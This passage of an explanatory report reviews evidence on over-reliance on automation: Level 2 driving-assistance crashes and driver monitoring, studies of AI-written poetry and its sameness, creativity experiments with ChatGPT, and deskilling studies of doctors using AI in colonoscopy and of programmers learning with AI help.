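| San Antonio, February 2024 (Ford) | Yes | Distraction from over-reliance, and a system that could not detect the stopped car |
| Philadelphia, March 2024 (Ford) | Yes | Alcohol, distraction, over-reliance and speeding |
| Naples, Florida, May 2026 (Tesla) | Yes, within the last 30 seconds | An overturned truck was blocking two lanes; the reason the car hit it is unclear |
| Katy, Texas, June 2026 (Tesla) | Yes, but the driver overrode it | The driver pressed the accelerator fully; the reason is unknown |
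| El Dorado Hills, California, September 2026 (Tesla) | Yes, within the relevant period | The car left the road and hit a tree; the cause is not established |
| Interstate 80, California, October 2026 (Tesla) | Reportedly | The driver was asleep when the car entered closed lanes and hit a police vehicle |

The crashes in Naples and El Dorado Hills killed a total of six people. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* reports that Tesla withheld the software versions and descriptions of both crashes as confidential business information. Outsiders cannot tell from the filings whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, or what they were doing at the time.

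The California crash described in Land Line's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes pile up in California* looks much more like over-reliance. Flares and cones marked the closed lanes, and the emergency vehicles had their lights flashing. The driver was asleep, although it is unclear whether he fell asleep because he trusted the car or because he was exhausted.

In Katy, a driver's Tesla left a residential street at more than 70 mph, in a 30 mph zone, and killed a woman inside her home. Associated Press (2026) reported that he had told police the self-driving software was on. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that he had engaged it, but data from the car show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

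The driver in this crash intervened, and his intervention sent the car into the house. In the usual account, the machine fails and an inattentive person doesn't step in. The NTSB has not yet determined why he pressed the pedal, so the automation may have played some indirect part. But the evidence does not establish that the crash was a failure of Full Self-Driving or a case of complacency.

A safeguard that stops the car when the driver does not respond to warnings could even contribute to a crash. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* covers two cases in October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a busy motorway and another vehicle hit it. The safeguard might have stopped the car because the driver had passed out or fallen asleep, or the car might have braked for an obstacle that did not exist. The public reports would not show which of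 these happened.

### Watching the driver with a camera

A camera aimed at the driver's face is a better check than a steering-wheel sensor because it can detect where the driver is looking. But the Ford in San Antonio had such a camera, and it classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. Its timer reset whenever the driver looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. The NTSB compared the system with the standard that Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, sets for its top ratings.

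| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Warns after one long look away of | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Adds up repeated short glances | No | Yes, to 10 seconds within any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated glances |
| Detects a phone held at the top of the wheel | No | Yes |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that added up those glances would probably have warned him again. In a test relevant to the Philadelphia crash, NTSB investigators had a man in a similar Ford look at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel, and the system recorded him as looking through the windshield.

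Drivers will probably learn the timing of a camera system's warnings, as the Tesla drivers learned theirs. But this would be less harmful than nudging a steering wheel, which does nothing for safety. A driver who has to look at the road for two seconds to silence a warning might see the stopped car. What a driver must do to silence the warning may therefore matter as much as how soon it sounds.

NTSB has called on NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. But no camera can tell whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it. NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from a wandering mind, and cameras are much better at detecting deliberate misuse.

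### Letting the driver steer too

Another remedy is to give the driver more to do. Some Level 2 systems allow shared steering, meaning they stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments within the lane. Others stop steering and may need reactivating. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of Ford and Nissan systems, which allowed shared steering, and General Motors and Tesla systems, which did not.

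The researchers showed owners videos from the driver's point of view and asked what they would do. In one, the car was about to pass a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving. They were also more likely to say they would steer towards the far side of their lane.

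This supports the view that how work is divided affects how people behave. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they have to switch the system back on each time. Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so if the design caused the difference, it did so without their understanding it.

But people may not do what they say they would do, especially with a truck weaving beside them. The owners also chose their own cars, and Ford or Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in ways that affect their answers. Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the result. Only a field study could show whether shared steering keeps drivers' eyes on the road or prevents crashes.

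### Removing the driver

Driverless cars do not need an attentive supervisor. Their safety record is also easier to interpret than Tesla's figures for supervised driving, because no human driver is there to correct the car's mistakes. A fair comparison between driverless taxis and human drivers still has to match the roads and the types of crash.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The cars have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that they meet federal safety standards. Tesla may have treated some of those standards as not applying to the cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles. It does not allege that any of them have crashed.

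A passenger in a Cybercab can't press the accelerator by mistake, as the driver in Katy may have done, but also can't brake if the car misses a hazard. Tesla relies on cameras alone to detect hazards, while other companies add radar or laser sensors. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving concerns crashes in which cameras missed hazards in poor visibility. In a supervised car, an attentive driver might make up for such a failure, but a Cybercab has no driver to do so.

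The most awkward case may be a car that fails too often to leave unsupervised but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert.

### Attention and driving skill

Most of this evidence concerns attention, which a driver can recover by looking up. The two field studies did not test whether people also become worse at driving by hand. A month would have been short for such a test, and the Volvo drivers still got plenty of practice, driving by hand more than three-fifths of the time.

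Crash records can't show whether automation has eroded a driver's skill. If a driver brakes too late, the data may show where he was looking, but not whether he would have braked sooner five years earlier. Takeover experiments measure how quickly people respond after a period of automation, but a slow response could reflect a poor grasp of the situation rather than a loss of skill.

To measure skill decay, researchers would have to test the same people's steering, braking and hazard detection before and after a year or more of heavy use of automated driving, and compare them with similar people who kept driving by hand. This test would still miss skills that new drivers never learned.

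## What happens to poems and their writers when AI does the writing

Unlike the driver of an automated car, a poet who leaves her writing to a chatbot never has to take over at 75 mph, and her readers may not notice that she has stopped writing. In several experiments, people could not tell AI poems from human ones. This makes it easy to rely on AI, because a poem that passes for a person's work seems to need no checking.

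### Whether readers can tell

In a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery, people without expertise in poetry tried to tell human poems from poems by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They also rated the AI poems higher for beauty and rhythm, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025).

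People with a background in the humanities did little better in a more recent test. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a seven-month workshop that taught OpenAI's GPT-4 to write Hebrew poems. In each session, the instructors introduced a principle of poetry, had the model draft poems, criticized the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarized the principle for use in later sessions. A commercial publisher later released a book of the model's poems under the pen name Naomi Efron.

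The researchers gave 50 humanities students and graduates six poems each, three by the model and three by established poets. The participants labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human, which is about what guessing would produce. But the test was so small that the true gap could plausibly be as large as 18 percentage points, which would mean that readers had some ability to tell the poems apart. The researchers had also selected the AI poems from a batch of 30, partly to avoid near-duplicates, so the participants saw what a model can produce with expert teaching and selection. Even with that teaching, the model never learned to keep up classical rhyme and metre.

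Marklová and colleagues tested AI poetry that nobody had improved or selected. They cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break and had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. The 126 readers each judged 16 stanzas, some by the model and some by the original poets. Overall, they guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time. Confident readers were no more likely to be right, and neither were those who knew more about poetry, though few of them were professionals.

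With contemporary poems, mostly free verse, readers were right only 40.2% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, so differences between the stanzas must have misled them. They thought the AI's contemporary stanzas made more sense than the human ones, and may have taken that as a sign of a human author. The model also rhymed more often than the poets did. Edgar and Hall (2025) report the same tendency in *Decoding the Black Box*, where ChatGPT defaulted to rhyme when adapting three Maya Angelou poems, only one of which rhymes.

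The Czech readers also rated how much they liked each stanza, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by actual author | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Average rating by the author the reader guessed | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Readers preferred the AI stanzas but disliked the stanzas they believed were by AI. Believing a stanza was by AI may have lowered their rating of it, or they may have assumed that anything they disliked was by AI. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly labelling poems as human or AI.

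The finding complicates the case for relying on AI to write a funeral poem. The mourners might like the chatbot's poem at least as much as one by the daughter. But if they value it partly because they believe she wrote it, part of their reason for valuing it is false.

### A million poems on request

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated more than 1.1 million English poems to find out how much AI poems resemble one another. They paired 15 poetic forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 subjects, and had each of 19 language models write a request for every pairing. Sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then each wrote a poem for every one of the roughly 70,000 requests.

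Each of the 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Human poets often use the word too, but the study doesn't give a comparable figure for them. Some models had more distinctive habits. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the Ministral models from the French company Mistral began about one poem in six with "in twilight's hush".

Each model used a few rhyming pairs over and over, though not for lack of words. Even when Matthews and Hamilton counted only rhymes within two lines of each other, each model produced between about 9,800 and 20,000 different pairs. The table gives the share of all uses that came from the most common 1% of rhyming pairs and of content words (words such as nouns and verbs that carry most of the meaning).

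| | The 16 models | Published human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Uses from the top 1% of rhyming pairs | 31–50% | 12% |
| Uses from the top 1% of content words | 46–62% | 25% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The human sample contains only 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. Repetition is harder to detect in a small sample. If every rhyming pair appears once, the top 1% of pairs accounts for just 1% of uses, even if the same poets might repeat themselves often over thousands of poems. The human poems also covered a different mix of forms and subjects, and they were published works collected by the Poetry Foundation, an American organization. Most people who ask a chatbot for a poem would not write at that level themselves.

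### Measuring how alike two poems are

Matthews and Hamilton measured the overlap between poems with Jaccard similarity. For two poems with sets of distinct content words *A* and *B*, it is:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

This is the number of content words that both poems contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0, for poems that share none, to 1, for poems that have exactly the same ones. Two haiku from the study, both responses to the same request for a poem about incarceration, show how it works.

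| Haiku | Model | Distinct content words |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold stone walls confine / Years stretch thin in silent cells / Hope whispers softly" | OLMo 3.1 32B | 12 |
| "Cold steel walls confine / Shadows dance upon the floor / Freedom's distant dream" | Llama 3.2 3B | 10 |

By a simple count, the two poems share three content words: "cold", "walls" and "confine". They contain 19 different content words in total (12 + 10 − 3), so their similarity is 3 ÷ 19, or about 0.16. This is close to the study's average of 0.159 for haiku by the same model on the same subject, even though these two came from different developers' models. Couplets were the least alike, averaging 0.082.

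A score of 0.16 misses much of the resemblance. It counts "stone" and "steel" as simply different, although the two opening lines describe nearly the same scene. It also ignores word order, so the matching openings don't raise it further. But some of the overlap may come from the subject, since anyone writing about prison is likely to mention walls. Matthews and Hamilton found that poems on the same subject by the same model were more alike than poems drawn at random, but they did not calculate this score for human poems. The score therefore cannot show how much more alike the AI haiku are than haiku by 16 people on the same subject would be.

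The study also covers no closed models, such as Claude or GPT-6, and the models that wrote the poems had at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The leading chatbots might repeat themselves less, or they might just overuse different words. Larger models in the study used more distinct rhymes, but rhyming words did not make up a significantly larger share of their vocabulary.

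Matthews and Hamilton also did not judge whether the poems were good or followed their forms. Shared words such as "light" don't measure a poem's quality. The requests gave little more than a form and a subject. A daughter who tells a chatbot what her father cooked on Sundays may get a poem that nobody else would. Matthews and Hamilton advise people who want variety to ask for something specific, though the experiment did not test personal details like these.

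People who write with AI's help may face a similar trade-off. Matthews and Hamilton cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI improved individual creative works but made them less diverse as a group. The writer benefits right away from a better poem, while the loss of variety mostly affects people who read a lot of poems.

### Ideas with and without ChatGPT

The sameness might disappear when people stop using the chatbot, or it might carry over into what they write alone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students in Beijing for a week and tested them again 30 days later. Each day that week, the students spent up to three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object and then proposed features for a product. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without it on the first and seventh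 days.

The table shows some of the results for the everyday objects. A higher similarity score means the answers were closer in meaning.

| | ChatGPT allowed? | Novelty: control group | Novelty: ChatGPT group | Similarity: control group | Similarity: ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | No | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 6 | Yes, for one group | 14.8 | 39.8 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Day 7 | No | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
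| Day 30 | No | Reports conflict | Reports conflict | 0.33 | 0.39 |

While the students had ChatGPT, their ideas scored much higher for novelty and usefulness. This was probably partly because Liu and colleagues added up the scores of all of a student's ideas, and ChatGPT can list many in three minutes. ChatGPT generally did not help students recognize the most novel idea on their own list. A poet who uses a chatbot to generate 20 possible last lines would still have to judge which one to keep.

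The advantage mostly vanished on day 7. Liu and colleagues write that creativity "reverts", and they warn of skill loss from long-term dependence, but a return to baseline does not show that ChatGPT harmed the students' ability. Evidence of harm would be the ChatGPT group doing worse than the control group, which the researchers did not find. On day 7, the ChatGPT group scored slightly higher for novelty, though this could be due to chance.

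The results reported for day 30 are inconsistent. According to the text, the groups did not differ in novelty, and one table gives nearly equal averages of 2.40 and 2.56. Another table gives a statistically significant difference of 3.69 points, apparently in favour of the students who had used ChatGPT. Neither version suggests that these students had become less creative.

The lasting similarity is more worrying. A month later, when everyone listed uses for a sponge unaided, the former ChatGPT users' answers were still more alike than the control group's. The ChatGPT users may have remembered the kinds of answers it tended to give. But the gap was small, at 0.06, and came from a single task. Each answer was also compared with many others, so unless the analysis allowed for this, the result looks more certain than a sample of 61 students justifies.

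### Coaching that backfired

In a larger study, some people did worse on their own after using AI. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one, 460 people listed creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group had no help, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and a third saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas. After a one-minute video game, everyone listed uses for a new object unaided.

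The people who had seen the strategies now came up with ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had AI help. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did not do significantly worse than the group without help.

In the other experiment, 640 people had to find a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had been given AI hints later solved about 11 percentage points fewer puzzles unaided than people who had been given no help. Again, those who had been given the AI's answers instead of hints did not do significantly worse.

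These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the view that the division of work decides the outcome. Coaching left the last step to people, which should have kept them in practice, yet only coaching was followed by a clear decline. Kumar and colleagues suggest that coaching gave people more to read and think about, and may have tired them. It might also have replaced methods that already worked for them. Each experiment took only 10 to 12 minutes, so the decline looks more like a brief disruption than the loss of a skill.

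The people who saw ready-made ideas could also have relied on them more. On a five-point scale for originality, the AI's ideas scored about half a point higher than the ones these people submitted. They may not have recognized how good the suggestions were, or they may have wanted to come up with their own ideas and not just get a high score, which would make it reasonable to ignore better suggestions.

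None of these tasks involved writing poetry. Listing uses for a sponge rewards quantity and surprise, and each word puzzle had one correct answer. A poet has to choose between words that would all make sense, listen to how they sound together and revise, sometimes for weeks. The experiments provide some evidence about how AI affects the search for ideas, but very little about whether a person who drafts with a chatbot will get worse at judging how a line sounds.

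### The "Your Brain on ChatGPT" study

Essay writing is closer to poetry because people have to find the words as well as the ideas. In the best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) divided 54 people into three groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without either. Each person wrote three essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

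During the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how activity at one electrode relates to activity at others. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from what they had just written. In the fourth session, people writing without ChatGPT for the first time in the study showed lower connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that these effects could build up into a "cognitive debt".

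*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence is too weak for such conclusions. Stanković and colleagues estimate that the study needed about 159 participants. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data, and it is unclear how they allowed for the false positives that so many tests can produce. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity does not necessarily mean that people thought less, because it could also reflect lower motivation, a change of strategy or shifts in attention.

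The trouble with quoting is also easy to explain, since someone who pastes in a paragraph has less reason to remember it than someone who worked it out word by word. Her trouble quoting it shows that she did not write the paragraph, but not that she has become unable to write one. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the group with no tools, so using an outside tool did not by itself cause the problem.

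The fourth session is the most relevant to lasting skill, but its results are mixed. The former ChatGPT users repeated phrases from their earlier sessions, which could be a sign of lasting influence. However, they were choosing from topics they had already written about, so some repetition was likely anyway. Kosmyna and colleagues report that human teachers gave these users' unaided essays high scores. A lasting loss of writing ability should have shown up in the essays as well as in the EEG.

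### Showing writers what they borrowed

If AI influences people's writing without their noticing, one remedy is to show them the influence. Welzel and Vincent's reflective writing interface, the tool that four students tried, does this with a side panel. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars in the panel rise as their draft becomes more like it. They can still keep the borrowed words.

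The measurements behind the tool show how subtle the influence can be. In the experiment with 47 people, Welzel and Vincent also used Jaccard similarity to compare people's answers with a complete AI response. On the analytical task, the average similarity was 0.128 for people who saw the response and 0.104 for people who never saw it. Few of those who saw it can have copied much word for word, yet 28 of the 47 said they would have answered their AI-assisted task differently without the suggestion.

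The four students used the bars in different ways. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some AI text, and another tried to push the bars down. A third concluded from the panel that they could rely on the AI more. The tool therefore gives writers information but doesn't define how much reliance is too much.

Writers can lower the panel's bars without writing more independently. Changing "stone walls" to "steel walls" reduces the word overlap but keeps the same idea. Writers might learn to make such changes just to lower the bars, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel without looking up. The tool also relies on writers to paste in everything they consulted. It would probably work best for people who already want to know how much they have borrowed.

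### Constraints, chance and collaborators

Poets have long let things other than their own intentions shape their poems. In 1920, the Dadaist Tristan Tzara published instructions for making a poem by cutting up a newspaper article, shaking the words in a bag and copying them in the order they came out. Raymond Queneau's *Cent mille milliards de poèmes* (1961) consists of ten sonnets whose lines are interchangeable. With ten choices for each of 14 lines, a reader can assemble 10¹⁴ different poems, far more than Queneau could have read. T. S. Eliot let Ezra Pound cut large parts of *The Waste Land*. Few people would say that these writers relied too much on chance or on other people.

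A poet could use a chatbot in the same spirit. She might ask it for 50 bad metaphors to find out what to avoid, or have it rewrite her stanza without the letter "e" and then keep the one phrase that surprises her. On this view, it doesn't matter where the words came from as long as she makes something of the result.

Some evidence suggests that such partnerships can produce good poems. Marklová and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Hitsuwari and colleagues, who asked people to rate the beauty of Japanese haiku. AI haiku with human intervention received higher ratings than both human haiku and AI haiku without intervention. The Hebrew workshop is another example, although it reversed the usual roles. The people set the exercises, criticized the drafts and rejected what didn't work, while the model wrote the lines.

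Criticizing and selecting AI-generated lines can demand a lot of literary judgement, but someone who does only that gets little practice in writing them. Neither study tested whether the people involved wrote better or worse on their own afterwards.

The older methods also differ from a chatbot in two ways that weaken the comparison. A constraint such as a sonnet's rhyme scheme usually makes the poet work harder, because she has to look for words she would not otherwise have considered, and a chatbot can do that search for her. Every slip of paper in Tzara's bag has the same chance of being drawn, but the models in Matthews and Hamilton's study produced certain words, such as "light", far more often than others. Different poets who used these models as a source of chance would therefore often get the same words.

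A human collaborator also has favourite words and ideas, but can work with only so many people. If Pound had edited every poem written in English in 1922, readers might have tired of seeing the effects of even his best advice. Popular chatbots can come much closer than any human editor to working on that many poems.

Chatbots also tend to do more than a poet might want. Edgar and Hall observe that chatbots help with creative writing by taking over the text and rewriting it to suit the user's needs. Pound, by contrast, proposed cuts that Eliot could accept or refuse. A poet who asks a chatbot whether her third line is too long may get a whole new poem, and has to insist if she wants only an answer.

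### Over-reliance when no line is wrong

Whether someone relies on AI too much depends on the task, and people who ask for a poem can have very different tasks in mind. Welzel and Vincent call the reuse of AI text "adoption" and keep "overreliance" for cases where the reuse does harm. They suggest that adoption becomes a concern when the writer does not realize how much the AI has shaped her text, when the adoption defeats the purpose of the task, or when the text misrepresents what she thinks.

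Even a poem with no false or clumsy lines can meet these conditions. Suppose the funeral poem gets every fact about the father right and describes a gentle, uncomplicated love, but the daughter's feelings were more mixed. The poem might misrepresent her, and she might accept it because it sounds like a typical funeral poem. An outside reader could not detect the problem, but she could by asking whether she would have said each line.

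The evidence that would reveal over-reliance therefore depends on what a person or a community wants from poetry.

| Purpose | What would count as relying too much | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A cheerful birthday card | Very little, if the recipient enjoys it | See how the recipient reacts |
| An honest tribute | Keeping lines that do not express what the writer means | The writer questions each line |
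| Becoming a poet | Leaving the chatbot to do the work that would teach her to write | Compare her unaided poems with those of similar writers who did not use one |
| A varied literature | So many people using similar drafts that their poems converge | Compare large numbers of poems |

The experiments on ideas and essays offer only indirect evidence about how AI affects people learning to write poetry. A proper test would follow beginners for a year or more, with some drafting alone, some asking a chatbot for criticism and some starting from its drafts. All of them would then write poems without the chatbot, and experienced poets would judge the poems without knowing who wrote them.

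AI can also make poems more alike even when no individual writer relies on it unreasonably. If 500 people each sent a magazine a poem by one of the Ministral models, and the models behaved as they did in the study, about 84 of the poems would begin "in twilight's hush". Each sender might have seen the phrase only once and liked it.

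## Whether skills fade after people work with AI

The experiments that took ChatGPT away from people doing creative tasks used short exercises, such as listing uses for a sponge, in which nobody had a trained skill to lose. Doctors, pilots and accountants have such skills, and programmers and students are trying to learn them. Researchers have tested people in all these groups without their automated tools.

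### What a study has to measure

As with driving skill, a fair test compares the change in unaided ability among people who used AI with the change among similar people who did not. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for unaided ability at the start and *K*₁ for unaided ability after a period of use, so the change is Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. The effect of AI is then:

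Δ*K* of the people who used AI − Δ*K* of the people who did not

Suppose experienced workers score 80 on a test, use AI for a year and then score 74 without it. If similar workers who didn't use AI slipped from 80 to 79 over the same year, AI accounts for five of the six points lost. Similarly, if beginners improve from 40 to 55 after using AI, but similar beginners who didn't use it improve from 40 to 65, AI reduced the first group's improvement by 10 points.

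Researchers who randomly assign people to groups can skip the first measurement, because large groups should start out about equal. Fan also wants the later test to come after a delay and include unfamiliar problems. Few studies meet all these conditions.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which she finds at least one. AI software can mark anything on the screen that looks like a polyp.

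Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the introduction, a random schedule determined which days the software was used. The researchers looked only at procedures without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months or so before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

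This fall of 6.0 percentage points is the study's main result. Budzyń and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio, which let them adjust for differences between the patients. Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 patients and none in 569, or odds of 0.40. Afterwards they found adenomas in 145 patients and none in 503, or odds of 0.29. The ratio of the second odds to the first is about 0.73, and a ratio below 1 means that detection fell. Adjusting for which doctor performed each procedure lowers the ratio to 0.70, and adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for the procedure lowers it to 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

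The study measured detection rates before and after the doctors began using the software, but it had no comparison group. All 19 doctors started at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered their detection rate. The random schedule doesn't rule this out, because it compares days with and without AI, and the same doctors worked on both.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase in workload might explain the result.

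The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only by splitting patients into two groups at age 60. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of the older group and 15% of the younger one, so age differences within each group could still affect the detection rate. However, the later patients included more men, which should have raised the rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that some differences between the patients remain after the adjustment. She also notes that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

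The results hardest to explain by a loss of skill alone come from the procedures done with AI. In randomized trials, AI typically raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both fall. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them do worse than usual whenever it is off.

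Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed how they behaved when the AI was off, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. A doctor used to waiting for marks on the screen may search less carefully when none appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Searching less carefully would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and a doctor might recover as soon as she noticed it, but patients whose adenomas she had missed would be no better off.

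### Thirteen doctors in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 procedures in total. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, which makes them the closest match to the Polish doctors.

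| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided procedures compared | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | On days without AI, while the doctors still used it on other days | After the AI had gone |
| Average number of procedures with AI per doctor | About 39, plus some that the researchers excluded | About 181 |
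| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | About 8% |
| Procedures with a find, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio without adjustment for patients | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Odds ratio adjusted for patients | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Not reported |

The interval around the Norwegian result is wide, although the result is often summarized as "no deskilling". Starting from 28.3%, the odds ratio at the low end, 0.76, would mean a fall to about 23%, and the one at the high end, 1.12, would mean a rise to about 31%. The result is therefore compatible with a loss of five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian and Polish intervals also overlap. If the unadjusted odds ratios measured the same thing, the difference between them would narrowly miss statistical significance, so chance might explain part of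 the disagreement.

The two studies measure slightly different things, though. The Norwegian study counted polyps of 5 mm or more, so doctors could have started to overlook smaller adenomas without affecting the count. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, barely changed, from 0.062 per procedure before to 0.063 after. Perhaps doctors in both countries became worse at finding small growths but no worse at finding dangerous ones. However, the Polish doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, too few to reveal a modest decline.

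Pedersen and colleagues stress that when researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A drop in attention might disappear once doctors stop using AI for good. If the drop lasted only a few weeks, it might not show in the average over the whole final phase.

The experienced Norwegian doctors performed several times as many procedures with AI as the Polish study recorded, and they had no alternating days without it. If using AI reduced skill, they should have lost more of it than the Polish doctors did.

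In Norway, changes in the mix of patients probably don't hide a loss of skill. In the final phase, fewer of the experienced doctors' patients came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer. Surveillance patients are the most likely to have polyps, so having fewer of them should have made the doctors' later results slightly worse.

The Norwegian study also lacks a comparison group, which matters most for its seven less experienced doctors. They found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Three doctors with low detection rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the last phase, and once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for who did the work, the odds of finding polyps were practically the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03). But these doctors were still learning, and without AI they might have improved over the roughly 17 months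 between the first and last phases.

In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 procedures over three years and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving without AI. This study matches the Polish situation better, since doctors worked with and without AI over the same period. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience could have offset a loss of skill, and this study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

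The three studies make it unlikely that every experienced doctor who uses this kind of software soon becomes much worse without it. They do not rule out a smaller loss, a temporary one, or one that takes ten years to appear. Sánchez classifies the Polish finding as a signal that other researchers should test, which seems right. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI would give stronger evidence than another comparison of one winter with the previous autumn.

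### Programmers learning a new library

Learners are easier to study because researchers can give them something unfamiliar to learn and randomly choose who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this at the AI company Anthropic with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All knew the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They completed two coding tasks with web search and written instructions, half of them also with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

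The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. The AI users took about 23 minutes to do the tasks instead of 25, a difference that could be due to chance, so they learned less without saving much time. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the engineers without AI ran into many more errors while they worked, and likely scored higher because they learned from fixing them.

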